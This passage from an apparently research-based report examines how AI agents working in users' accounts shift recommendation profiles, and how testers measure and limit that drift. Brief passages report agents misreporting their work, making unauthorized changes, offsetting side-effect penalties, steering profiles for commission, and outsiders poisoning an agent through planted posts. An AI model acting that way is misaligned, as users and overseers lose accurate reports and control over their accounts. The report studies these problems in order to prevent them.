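5. Keep using both accounts in the same way for several weeks, and repeat the recordings to see the drift fade. Leaving them idle could make the drift seem permanent, since some services forget an interest only when newer activity displaces it. The pace should also be normal. Hosseinmardi and colleagues squeezed months of viewing into two or three days and could not rule out that slower viewing would give different results.

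When an agent's work on one site may affect another, the recordings have to cover both. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) provides a design for measuring such effects. Each logged-out account first watched one sports video, because YouTube's home page stayed empty until then, and recorded the home page. Each day for five days, it then visited 20 news articles and returned to YouTube. A control group read no articles. Some accounts used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and others used Brave, which blocked it.

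In preliminary results from 100 accounts, Chouaki and colleagues found that the videos recommended in Chrome became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a standard similarity measure. They found no such increase in Brave. They give no margin of error, so the Chrome increase may be noise, but the comparison between browsers is worth copying. If an agent's hotel search changes another site's content only when the browser allows tracking, tracking probably caused the change.

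Reusing an account for a second errand is risky because earlier activity may affect later recordings. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once for this reason. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 accounts after clearing the watch history through the "Your data in YouTube" page, and their first recordings afterwards showed no sign of the earlier topics. A tester who can't confirm a reset this way should start with new accounts.

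Building a believable history is probably the most laborious step. For *PERSONATRAIL*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) had an agent browse live websites as 100 invented users, each with consistent preferences, to test whether other agents could use the resulting histories. A tester could replay such histories to give new accounts a past. Histories recorded from people would be better, though, because those made by an agent may already reflect its habits.

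### Three baselines

How to interpret the result depends on what happens in the comparison account. Suppose toys' share of the home page rises by 0.4 percentage points in accounts with no errand, by 1.0 where a person looks for the nephew's present by hand, and by 15.0 where the agent looks for it.

| Baseline | Agent's rise minus the baseline's | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 14.6 points | The errand and the agent together |
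| The user doing it by hand | 14.0 points | What the agent adds |
| The agent doing it with other settings | Depends on the settings | Whether one way of running the agent leaves less behind |

Using an account with no task as the baseline attributes the effects of the task itself to the agent. The error is small here but could be large in an apartment search, where a person might open as many pages as the agent. Comparing two versions of an agent misses the effects they share, so if both fill the page with toys, the difference between them is zero. That comparison can still show a builder whether an update has made things worse.

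Only the second baseline isolates what the agent adds, and it is the hardest to run because people shop differently. It is better to have 20 people do the errand, one in each control account, and give up when they normally would than to use a script that always opens six pages. The script would be easier to run, but its result would depend on the number of pages chosen. The participants should use the same type of device as the agent, with the same software installed, since the Doubao phone seems to have triggered bans even with its agent switched off.

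Some people would never do the errand without an agent. For them, comparing against the no-task baseline better shows what changes in their account, although it doesn't separate the effects of the errand from those of the agent.

### What to calculate

Suppose an account's home page is 50% running shoes, 46% cookbooks and 4% toys before the errand, and 42% shoes, 39% cookbooks and 19% toys afterwards.

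| Measure | Calculation | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic share | Items on the errand's topic divided by all items | Toys rise from 4% to 19% | Misses changes in other topics |
| Overlap of lists | Items in both lists divided by items in either (the Jaccard index) | Two lists of 10 with 4 items in common: 4/16 = 25% | Ignores order and counts normal turnover as change |
| Distance between topic distributions | Half the sum of the changes in each topic's share, ignoring signs | ½ × (8 + 7 + 15) = 15 points | Depends on how the tester defines topics |
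| Ad interests | Interests added to or removed from the account's ad settings page | "Toys" appears: one added | The service may list few interests or none |
| Half-life | Time until half of the initial drift has gone | Drift falls from 14 points to 7 in two weeks | Needs weeks of recordings |

Topic share is the easiest measure to interpret if the tester picks the topic before the test, because someone who looks through fifty topics afterwards will probably find one that rose by chance. The distance between distributions can catch effects that nobody predicted, such as a shop starting to show school bags because the toys suggest that the user has a child. This distance can't be negative, so chance alone makes it greater than zero, and it means little until the tester has measured it between identically treated accounts.

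The Jaccard index ignores the order of items. To take order into account, a tester can calculate the share of items that two lists have in common in the top one, the top two and so on, then average those shares. If two lists of three items are the same except that the first two items are swapped, the Jaccard index is 100%, but the average is 67% (from 0%, 100% and 100%).

Each list on a page needs its own calculation, because an average over all the lists could hide a large change in one of them. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), a study of Amazon, collected 15 types of recommendation. One of them, "Inspired by your shopping trends", appeared on the home page only after an account bought a product or added one to the cart, so it would not appear for an agent that only looks at products.

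If drift shrinks by the same fraction every week, the half-life follows from any two recordings:

half-life = days between recordings × ln 2 / ln(earlier drift / later drift)

A fall from 14.0 to 9.8 points in seven days gives a half-life of 13.6 days. The tester should record how many clicks the account made in that time, because toys might disappear sooner from a busier user's recommendations. A YouTube test would need separate half-lives for the sidebar and the home page, which changes more slowly.

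All five measures describe drift. To find out whether the drift is pollution, the tester can show each person the saved lists from accounts built on that person's history, without revealing which account had the agent, and ask which items they would want to see. If people want fewer of the items from the agent's account, the agent has made the recommendations worse.

### Finding the noise floor

Two accounts with identical histories still see different posts. Boeker and Urman (2022) measured this difference in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*. In 11 control scenarios in the summer of 2021, pairs of matching accounts scrolled through their feeds without liking, following or lingering on anything. On average, 66% of the posts differed between the two accounts when each saw about 150 posts per run, and 70% differed when each saw about 90.

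So if a tester ran an agent in one TikTok account and found that 70% of the posts differed from those in the account's twin, the agent might have had no effect. Topics seem somewhat steadier than individual posts, since 59% of hashtags differed in the longer runs. This is another reason to prefer topic share to overlap. These figures come from one service several years ago, so they can't serve as the noise floor for another test.

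Each test needs some pairs of accounts that get the same treatment, to measure its own noise floor. The Amazon audit had 36 accounts that built up histories, two controls that did not, and two twins that copied the controls exactly. Any difference between a control and its twin was noise. Two pairs can show that there is noise but are too few to estimate how much it varies, so ten or more would be better.

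The tester then calculates each measure for these pairs as for the others. Suppose the change in toys' share differs between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 4 points. A difference of 5 points in a single pair with an agent would be unremarkable, but an average of 5 points over 20 such pairs would be hard to explain by chance.

The Amazon audit also reduced noise by running all accounts at the same time, from the same location and on identically configured machines. Timing matters because services change during a test. Boeker and Urman saw the difference between paired feeds drop sharply around weekends and suspected software updates. A tester who ran the agent one week and the controls the next could mistake such a change for drift.

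### A worked example with 20 pairs

Suppose the tester has 20 pairs of shopping accounts. In each pair, the agent looks for the present in one account and a person looks for it in the other. Toys' average share of the home page changes as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts | 4.0% | 19.0% | +15.0 points |
| Controls, by hand | 4.2% | 5.2% | +1.0 point |
| Drift | | | 14.0 points |

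Subtracting the controls' change removes the toys that the errand would have brought anyway and any general increase, such as one from a Christmas promotion. It also removes the small difference between the groups at the start.

The tester finds the margin of error by calculating this difference for each pair and measuring how much the 20 results vary. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the standard error of the average is 10/√20, or 2.24 points. For 20 pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors, or about 4.7 points, on either side of the average. The agent therefore adds between 9.3 and 18.7 points on average, an effect that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

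The interval describes the average, not what any one user should expect. With a standard deviation of 10 points, some pairs could show a difference of 30 points and others none. Some of that variation is noise, but some may come from real differences in how strongly accounts respond.

The number of pairs needed to detect a smaller effect is roughly:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

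Here 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect an effect of 5 points, the tester needs 7.84 × (10/5)², or about 32 pairs, which a correction for small samples raises to 34. An effect of 2 points would require 196 pairs, so it makes sense to decide first on the smallest effect that would matter to a user.

Longer recordings help less than extra accounts. If each recording covers 100 recommendations, and each recommendation is an independent draw, chance in the draws has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. That makes up only 28% of the total variance, since the overall standard deviation is 10 points. Recording 200 recommendations instead would lower the overall standard deviation to 9.3 points and the number of pairs needed from 32 to 27.

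Fading is harder to measure than the initial jump. Suppose the drift has fallen to 7.0 points after two weeks and the pairs vary as much as before. The interval is then 2.3 to 11.7 points, so anywhere from a sixth to five-sixths of the original 14 points might have faded. With 20 pairs, a tester could report that the drift was still present but could not estimate its half-life precisely.

### Turning an audit of X around

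*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published audit of this kind with AI-driven accounts. The audit varied the account and kept the behaviour fixed. It ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. For each post, GPT-4o decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

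Behind the accounts were 14 personas, each a written description with demographic details and political views based on US survey data. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty kept the persona's own profile, while three further groups of 20 changed the location, the age or the gender that X could see. The prompt stayed the same, so the accounts went on behaving like the original persona. Morosini and colleagues express the effect of a changed attribute as:

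Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. S stands for the attributes X can see, and π is the rule for behaviour, here the prompt. E is the expected value, which the researchers estimate by averaging over accounts. For example, s₁ and s₀ could be declared ages of 55 and 25 for accounts that behave like the same progressive voter.

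Each account also divided its time between two feeds, the algorithmic For You and the chronological Following. On average, the share of toxic posts was 39% higher in For You than in Following, the share of polarizing posts was 32% higher, and the share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher. The share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning personas and close to zero for right-leaning ones.

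Changing the visible age, gender or location had no clear effect on average. Two of 18 estimates were significant, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But within personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in different directions. Joint tests also indicated that the persona effects were not all zero. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

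To measure an agent's effect, a tester can reverse the design by keeping the account's attributes and history fixed and varying the behaviour:

Δs(agent, hand) = E[Y | S = s, π = agent] − E[Y | S = s, π = hand]

The two behaviour rules should differ only during the errand, and Y should come only from recordings made afterwards. Otherwise the test would count the toy pages the agent opened as recommendations the shop made.

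The reversed design is more sensitive to errors in how GPT-4o imitates people. GPT-4o may not react to posts as a person would, but in the original design most of this error cancels because both groups share it. The reversed design compares behaviours, so if the "by hand" accounts behave unlike real shoppers, the estimate of what the agent adds will be wrong by the same amount.

Subtracting the Following feed removes changes in what people on X are posting about, but an agent that follows new accounts changes that feed too, so the subtraction would hide part of the agent's effect. In a shop, the tester could use the bestseller page that logged-out visitors see for comparison, since a single agent can hardly influence it.

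Averaging across personas can also hide changes. An agent could push one user towards luxury hotels and another towards hostels, leaving the average price level almost unchanged. Reporting results separately for each type of account would reveal these shifts, as would measuring the distance between topic distributions, which counts movement in any direction. Morosini and colleagues used only new X accounts and warn that established users might get different results. New accounts probably exaggerate the effect of an agent's errand, since they have little history to dilute it.

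### Live accounts and test environments

Tests on live accounts measure what matters to users, but they are noisy, slow and hard to repeat. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) lists ads, pop-ups, cached user data and app updates among the reasons that live apps behave differently from one run to the next. Most benchmarks are designed to remove such variation, but some of it is what a drift test is meant to measure.

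In a test environment, the tester controls everything, including the data an app stores. AppWorld simulates everyday tasks in nine apps, with 457 operations that an agent can call. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) explains that AppWorld's tests examine the final state of the data and can detect collateral damage.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them for clinics and offices. It compares files, database records and other stored state before and after each run. In one run an agent reported that it had added a new patient, but the check found the wrong insurance number in the database.

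With prompts written by experts, GPT-5.4 left no unwanted changes in any of the 28 tasks, but it completed only one. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 and left unwanted changes in three. A drift test also needs to measure both drift and task completion, because an agent that opens no pages will have a perfect drift score without completing its task.

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating a personal account. Its simulated computer belongs to Michael Scott, the manager from the television series *The Office*, who is already signed in to 17 web apps. He has 155 past orders from shops and 10,746 visits in his browser history. Events carry over between apps, so a food order produces a bank charge and a confirmation email.

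None of the three environments appears to include a recommender that learns from what the agent does. The LegacyWorld tasks involve no recommendations. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe AppWorld's operations and stored data but not ranking, so a tester should inspect its code before assuming it has no recommender that learns. MyPCBench has an Amazon-style shop with "personalized recommendations", but Jang and colleagues don't say these respond to clicks. They also restore the whole computer to its original state before every task, which would erase any drift.

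Existing checks for unwanted changes would probably miss the problem too. Forty page views are all correct log entries, unlike a wrong insurance number. The harm comes later, when a recommender uses them.

Adding a recommender to an environment like MyPCBench would take several changes. The shop would have to log searches, views and viewing time as well as orders, and a ranking formula would have to read that log on each page load. The catalogue would need many more than its present 90 products, since a home page can't drift far when the shop has only a handful of toys. The environment would also need a simulated user who keeps shopping after the errand, so that the tester can watch the drift fade.

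In *The Like Trap*, Xing and colleagues ran an OpenClaw agent for 400 rounds for each of 50 simulated users, and the agent's likes affected what the feed showed next. Posts designed to exploit this came to fill a large part of the feed. The agent could only like a post, refresh or do nothing, and it had no task to complete, so the experiment does not measure the effects a delegated agent leaves behind. But it shows that connecting an agent to a feed that responds to it is technically manageable.

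The main benefit would be that a tester could make two identical copies of Michael Scott's computer. The tester could let the agent shop in one, replay a person's shopping in the other, and then run the same simulated user in both. If both copies used the same random numbers, the noise floor would be zero, and the tester could detect a very small effect from a single pair.

The size of that effect would still depend on the formula the tester put in, as in the earlier calculations for the forty toy clicks. Test environments are therefore better for comparing agents, ideally under several formulas, while live accounts are better for measuring how much a particular service reacts.

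### Measuring one real user's account

A user who wants to know how an agent changed her account has no matched account to compare it with. She can compare the account with its earlier state and check which of the agent's actions the service recorded.

Many services provide the record of actions on an activity page, in a downloadable copy of the account's data, or both. People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, which companies normally have a month to provide. The user should save the activity page and request a copy of the data before the errand, note when the agent starts and stops, and request another copy afterwards. After checking whether the export uses her time zone, she can match the entries to the agent's own log.

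Suppose the agent's log lists 40 product pages and the export contains 37 of them. The shop has attributed at least 37 of the agent's views to the user. The other three may be missing because of a delay, or because the export leaves some records out. The comparison can confirm that the agent's actions entered the record, but not how much weight the recommender gave them. Exports may include a list of inferred interests, but they seldom include the long lists of numbers that many recommenders use. An empty list of ad interests is weak evidence that the shop inferred nothing, since Amazon listed interests for only three of the nine accounts in the smart-speaker experiment.

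She can estimate the effect on recommendations by saving her home page at the same time every day, from two weeks before the errand until several weeks after it. If toys average 4% of the recommendations beforehand, with a standard deviation of 2 points, then 19% on the day after the errand is far outside the normal range. But 7% would be only 1.5 standard deviations above average, which could easily be chance.

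She should also follow a topic that the agent never touched, such as garden tools. If toys and garden tools both jump on the same day, the shop has probably changed its home page. This check can't rule out every other cause, since a Christmas promotion would raise toys but not garden tools.

Someone who sends an agent on many errands can measure the change better by choosing at random whether it works signed in. Before each errand that doesn't require a login, she tosses a coin to choose between her signed-in account and logged-out mode. After ten or twenty errands, she compares the home pages that followed each mode. The errands need to be far enough apart for the drift from one to fade before the next, and the comparison covers only tasks that work without a login. But it uses her real account and history, which new accounts can't reproduce.

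The services' rules also limit testers who create accounts in bulk. Boeker and Urman noted that TikTok prohibited scraping for commercial purposes and argued that their academic study was exempt. A company testing its own product could not easily make that argument. Morosini and colleagues relied on a US court decision about research that violates terms of service and worked with a law clinic. To avoid detection, they added human-like delays and routed each account through a matching IP address.

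Even a lawful test can lose accounts, and the losses can distort the result. X temporarily locked some of the accounts in that audit, although the researchers found no sign that this affected some groups more than others. That may not hold in an agent test. If a shop locks mainly the accounts where the agent was most active, the remaining accounts will understate the drift, so the tester should report how many accounts each group lost. A builder can avoid part of this problem, and get more realistic histories, by getting the service's permission or recruiting volunteers who let the agent work in their existing accounts.

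## Deciding whether an agent should predict these effects

Suppose a test with matched accounts shows that gift errands add 14 percentage points to toys' share of the home page. The agent's builder could have the agent predict and limit this drift, like any other side effect. Or the builder could keep the agent's activity out of the profile, since the agent can't see the state it would have to predict. Some would leave the problem to the shop, which runs the recommender. Others would do nothing, because the drift fades and might help the user by confusing advertisers.

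Whether an agent should predict these effects varies by errand. It depends mainly on how much the drift in personalization could harm the user and how burdensome a precaution would be, and less often on how accurately the agent can predict the drift.

### Penalties for side effects

The best argument for having the agent predict these effects is that only the agent knows both that the toys are for a nephew and which page it is about to open. The shop doesn't know who the toys are for, and the user doesn't see the agent's clicks.

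Reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good outcomes, offers a way to use that knowledge. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some subtract a general penalty for change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

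Here r is the reward for the task, s the state of the world, a the agent's action, and s′ the baseline state. The function d measures the distance between the actual and baseline states, and β sets how much that distance matters. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by walking around it, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette. An agent shopping for a gift can avoid only some of its side effects, since it must open some toy pages but perhaps not forty.

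Relative reachability defines the distance as the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, and each step needed to get there multiplies it by a discount γ. If x is a home page with less than 5% toys, then under the 2% rule described earlier, it takes 120 other clicks to return there after the errand. With γ = 0.99, R falls to 0.99¹²⁰, or 0.30, a loss of 0.70 compared with doing nothing. If the user had opened six toy pages by hand, it would take 41 clicks and R would be 0.66, so the agent's additional loss is 0.36. With γ = 1 the loss disappears, because the measure counts only changes that nobody can reverse. The calculation also assumes that the agent could make the 120 clicks itself, which the user is unlikely to want.

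Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, Qᵢ is the value the agent could still obtain on goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. In their small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals could be enough to prevent side effects. For the gift errand, a builder could set the goals of finding shoes, cookbooks and toys from the home page. The values below are invented, with the whole errand treated as one action.

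| Goal | Value after doing nothing | After the agent opens 6 pages | After it opens 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find running shoes | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Find a cookbook | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Find a toy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total change, divided by 1.6 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Suppose the gift is worth 1.0 to the user if the agent opens forty pages and 0.9 if it opens six. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the totals are 0.50 and 0.82, so the agent opens six. The calculation also counts the better chance of finding a toy as a change, so it would penalize an agent that improved a new climber's profile by booking lessons.

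The future-tasks method rewards the agent for leaving possible later tasks easy to complete. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a task that takes N steps has a value of γᴺ. Suppose that before the errand the user can reach running shoes in one step and toys in five, and afterwards the numbers swap. With γ = 0.9, the two values are 0.90 and 0.59, which add up to 1.49 both before and after, so the basic method's reward doesn't reflect the harm. A version with a baseline caps each task's value at what it would have been without the agent, which lowers the total to 0.59 + 0.59, or 1.18.

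The paper gives every possible goal the same weight. If nine in ten of the user's future purchases are shoes and the goals are weighted to match, even the basic method shows a loss, from 0.87 to 0.62. Weighting goals this way brings the method closest to measuring pollution, which depends on what the user will want next. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots. In one example, a robot that plans only for its current task puts a block where the next task needs space and then has to move it again.

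### Where hidden state breaks the calculation

The shopping agent can't see the profile the way the robot can see its blocks. If the agent calculates the distance from what is on the screen, the penalty for opening a toy page is zero, because the page looks the same whether or not the shop has updated the profile.

An agent can't easily learn these effects by practice. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator and trained it for 10,000 episodes on small grids. An agent that ran one gift errand a day in a real account would need 27 years to complete 10,000 errands.

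Delay makes this harder. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the agent compares each step only with doing nothing from that point on, it has no reason to close the door once it is open, because the vase will break by default. Similarly, once the toy clicks are in the log, the app will show toys tomorrow by default, so the agent has no reason to delete the clicks from the viewing history. Comparing with the state before the errand would give it a reason, but can also encourage it to make extra clicks to restore the profile.

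An agent can still make a rough prediction without seeing the profile. Because shops personalize what they show, it can guess that opening forty toy pages will bring more toy recommendations, but not how many more. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the exact values with scores from any source, including smaller models. One of those scores could be a guess about profile drift. But the method tunes the weight on the penalty by observing the harm after each action, and nobody observes the harm from that drift.

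### What counts as a consequence in current research

Agents could learn to recognize drift from labelled examples, but the main datasets leave it out. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) drew on workshops with 12 experts and sorted the effects of phone actions into ten categories, such as effects on other users and how easily someone can undo the action. It excluded "passive" effects, such as a change in a social media feed after scrolling, as too subtle and hard to quantify.

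The exclusion is only partial. The researchers' final table has a row for lasting or subtle effects, with the example that interacting with one type of video changes the future feed. They left that row's category and one other out of their model tests because nearly all the actions they had recorded had immediate effects.

Annotators rated 209 recorded tasks as having minimal, moderate or significant impact, and five models tried to match their ratings. The best, a version of GPT-4, did so 58% of the time, while answering "moderate" every time would have scored 49%. In samples from two older collections of phone tasks, which consisted mostly of browsing and searching, annotators rated fewer than 8% of the tasks in either sample as having more than minimal impact. People therefore seem most willing to let agents browse and search alone, which is the kind of activity that produces implicit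 feedback.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites. Its "safe" label covers actions that don't change any state, and the paper's examples include following links and using a site's search bar. Training on the labels raised a small model's accuracy from 37% to 80%. But a model that learned the labels perfectly would still label at least 29 of the 32 actions in the Lisbon hotel search as safe.

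Newer tests of side effects also assume that reading changes nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares every change an agent makes in email, calendar and ticket tasks with the changes the user authorized. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The test ignores reads, so it would record no changes from forty toy views. *StateForge* (2026), a method for generating practice environments, requires that reads leave the state unchanged and discards environments with failures it can't repair. A realistic shop would fail this check if its developer had labelled product views as reads. The assumption is sensible for a calendar, but an agent trained in such environments never encounters a page view that changes anything.

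Systems that predict further ahead could more easily include drift in their predictions. In *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts an action's immediate and later effects and checks them against written policies. For example, it could flag a Python upgrade made for one project that would break other software needing the old version. The system scored above 97.6% on safety in two benchmarks. It works from the visible screen and recent steps, and its long-range predictions mostly concern whether the task will succeed. A builder could add a policy against filling a personal account with somebody else's interests, though nobody seems to have tested one.

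A correct prediction can leave out what matters. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), people judged 3,000 predictions of web actions from ten open models and found 86.1% of them plausible. But in the cases where the agent should have asked the user or stopped, the predictions included only 23% to 38% of the decisive evidence. For instance, a model might correctly predict that a software update will install but omit that it comes from an unverified source. Similarly, "The product page will open" is accurate but leaves out any effect on the profile. None of the benchmark's five types of risk involves personalization.

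### Isolation, the platform and doing nothing

Isolating an agent's activity from the user's account avoids these difficulties. A logged-out search adds nothing to the account's profile, so it doesn't matter whether toys would have made up 4% of that profile or 55%. Zhang and colleagues found in their study of Reddit posts and interviews that some users already run agents on separate systems. But some tasks need the account, and someone has to decide which of the others to isolate, which requires at least a rough prediction of the effects.

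The shop could deal with drift more precisely, because it holds the log and knows how much each click counts. *Prediction Is Not Memory* (2026) points out that a click can help predict what someone will do next and still distort their lasting profile, so it treats whether the click may change that profile as a separate decision. A shop could suggest toys for an afternoon without adding them to the lasting profile. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) represents each user with a written profile that the user can read and edit. An agent could compare the profile before and after an errand, and the user could delete a line about toys.

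Shops could also tell agents which requests they count as signs of interest. There is some evidence that this helps. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), interfaces that made the effects of actions explicit reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points, although the study dealt with lost responses rather than personalization.

None of this helps someone who uses a shop that hasn't adopted it, and a shop that sells toys has little reason to treat forty toy views as a mistake. Platforms may also be unable to tell which of an agent's actions reflect the user's preferences. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* suggests detecting agents and excluding them from the data that trains recommenders. If a shop also excluded agents' activity from individual profiles, it would discard the record of an agent ordering the user's favourite coffee along with the toy views.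 *Behind the Prompt* found that an agent's individual actions don't reveal whether the agent chose them or its operator directed them.

Doing nothing is often reasonable too. The donated TikTok histories showed that some feeds change so much from day to day that the drift may soon disappear, and people can easily scroll past a few unwanted recommendations. People may also look at shop home pages less as agents do more of the shopping. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify expect humans to remain the final judges of entertainment and art (*Who Are We Recommending To?*, 2026). If they are right, drift would do more harm in a music account than in a grocery account.

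The claim that drift protects privacy is weaker. Stray clicks protect privacy only if they hide something true, and even the purpose-built decoys that Jeong and colleagues tested hid it only partly. An errand about a relative's illness can also add a damaging false entry to the user's profile, so someone who wants noise would do better with a tool that produces it on harmless subjects.

### When a prediction is worth acting on

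A simple rule helps to choose between these answers. The agent should act on a prediction of drift when:

p × C > K + L

Here p is the probability that the task will cause drift the user would mind, and C is the harm that drift would do to the user. K is the burden of checking, including any interruption, and L is the loss in task quality from taking a precaution. The precaution is worthwhile when p is above the break-even probability, (K + L) / C. In the table, the precaution is to work logged out, and all the amounts are invented.

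| | Present for a nephew | Drug for the user's mother | Videos for a school essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of unwanted drift (p) | 50% | 5% | Unclear |
| Cost of that drift (C) | €0.50 | €200 | €5 |
| Expected cost (p × C) | €0.25 | €10 | Up to €5 |
| Checking plus lost quality (K + L) | €3.10 | €0.60 | €1 |
| Break-even probability | Above 100% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Decision | Use the account | Search logged out | Depends on p |

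If the agent logged out, the gift buyer would lose a €3 member discount, which is worth more than keeping toys off the home page. The agent doesn't need to predict drift, because logging out wouldn't be worthwhile even if drift were certain. Without the discount, the cost of logging out (K + L) would fall to €0.10, and logging out would be worthwhile.

The drug search could lead to health ads on a screen that colleagues can see, or to an entry in advertisers' records that the user can't delete. A logged-out search finds the same information, so the agent only needs to know that the risk is above 0.3%. Even if the precaution removed only half the risk, because a tracker still recognized the laptop's IP address, it would save €5 and cost €0.60. Many people would refuse to put a price on such exposure. A builder can avoid the question by isolating every search about health, debt, religion or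 sex by default.

Accurate prediction matters only when the break-even point falls within the range of plausible probabilities, as it does for the essay videos. The TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues found such large differences between topics that the chance of unwanted drift could be well below 20% or close to certain, so a test with matched accounts would be worth running. In the other two cases, the agent's inability to see the profile doesn't affect the decision.

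The rule should cover the whole task, not each click. The expected cost of the toy drift is less than one cent per page, so an agent that checked each page separately would never take a precaution, however many pages it opened. An agent that checked the standing apartment search day by day would have the same problem, because no single day matters much.

### From predicting a profile to steering it

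An agent that can predict how clicks change a profile can also choose clicks to change it. Users may want this. For example, someone tired of celebrity news could ask an agent to watch woodworking videos until the feed improves. The danger is that an agent could also steer the profile in ways the user didn't request.

A penalty meant to prevent drift could cause such steering by accident. In a 2018 experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent and the penalty was for departing from that baseline. The researchers call this offsetting. A shopping agent with a similar penalty could buy the present and then open 120 pages of shoes and cookbooks. The home page would look normal again, but the log would contain 160 clicks the user never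 made, and the shop might conclude that the user is about to spend a lot on shoes.

An agent could also interfere with changes in the user's own taste. If the user is losing interest in running, an agent rewarded for keeping future shoe purchases easy has a reason to keep clicking on shoes. The baseline in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues removes this incentive, but their proof assumes that actions have predictable results, which isn't true in a real recommender.

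Recommenders present a similar danger because a system rewarded for clicks can do better either by learning what people like or by shifting their tastes towards things that are easier to predict and supply. The number of clicks doesn't distinguish between the two. In the shopping simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the feedback loop concentrated overall demand on fewer items, although nobody had set that as a goal.

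An agent could use the same loop deliberately. Suppose three in ten of the user's purchases come from the recommended list, and the agent's clicks raise one brand's share of that list from 10% to 30%. If the user picks from the list in proportion to those shares, the brand's share of all the user's purchases rises by 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percentage points. A company that earns commission on sales would have a reason to allow this, though there is no published evidence that any agent does it.

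Outsiders can also steer a profile through an agent. Xing and colleagues planted posts in stages, so that each like from the agent helped bring later, less similar posts into the feed. They restarted the agent's session every round, and it remembered nothing from earlier sessions, but its likes accumulated in the recommender. Clearing an agent's memory would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

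A workable limit is to let an agent use its predictions to skip an action or choose another route, but not to add clicks to shape the profile unless the user asks. A tester can check the agent's log to see whether every page it visited had some use in the task. Penalizing improvements as well as losses, as Turner and colleagues do, also gives the agent less reason to try to improve a profile uninvited. On a service with a written profile, the agent could propose an edit for the user to approve, which is easier to check than a long series of clicks.

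### Proceeding, informing or asking

The decision rule determines whether a precaution is worthwhile, but some of the costs are ones that only the user can judge. For drift, a builder could use these defaults:

| Situation | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little is at stake | Proceed and keep a log | Reordering the usual coffee |
| A precaution costs almost nothing | Take it without asking | Looking up a drug while logged out |
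| The user may notice the drift or want to undo it | Proceed, then inform the user | Opening forty toy pages |
| A precaution has a cost that only the user can judge | Ask once, before starting | Giving up a discount to protect a carefully kept account |
| The subject is sensitive and the task needs the account | Explain the risk and wait for approval | Comparing treatments in a signed-in pharmacy account |

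The agent can inform the user in one sentence: "I opened 40 toy pages in your account, so you may see more toys for a while." The shop won't provide this explanation, and a link to the viewing history would make it more useful.

The agent should limit how many questions it asks. Zhang and colleagues list excessive confirmations among the ways agents disrupt people's work, and asking about every action in the Lisbon search would mean 32 prompts. One question at the start is enough, and the agent can remember the answer for that site.

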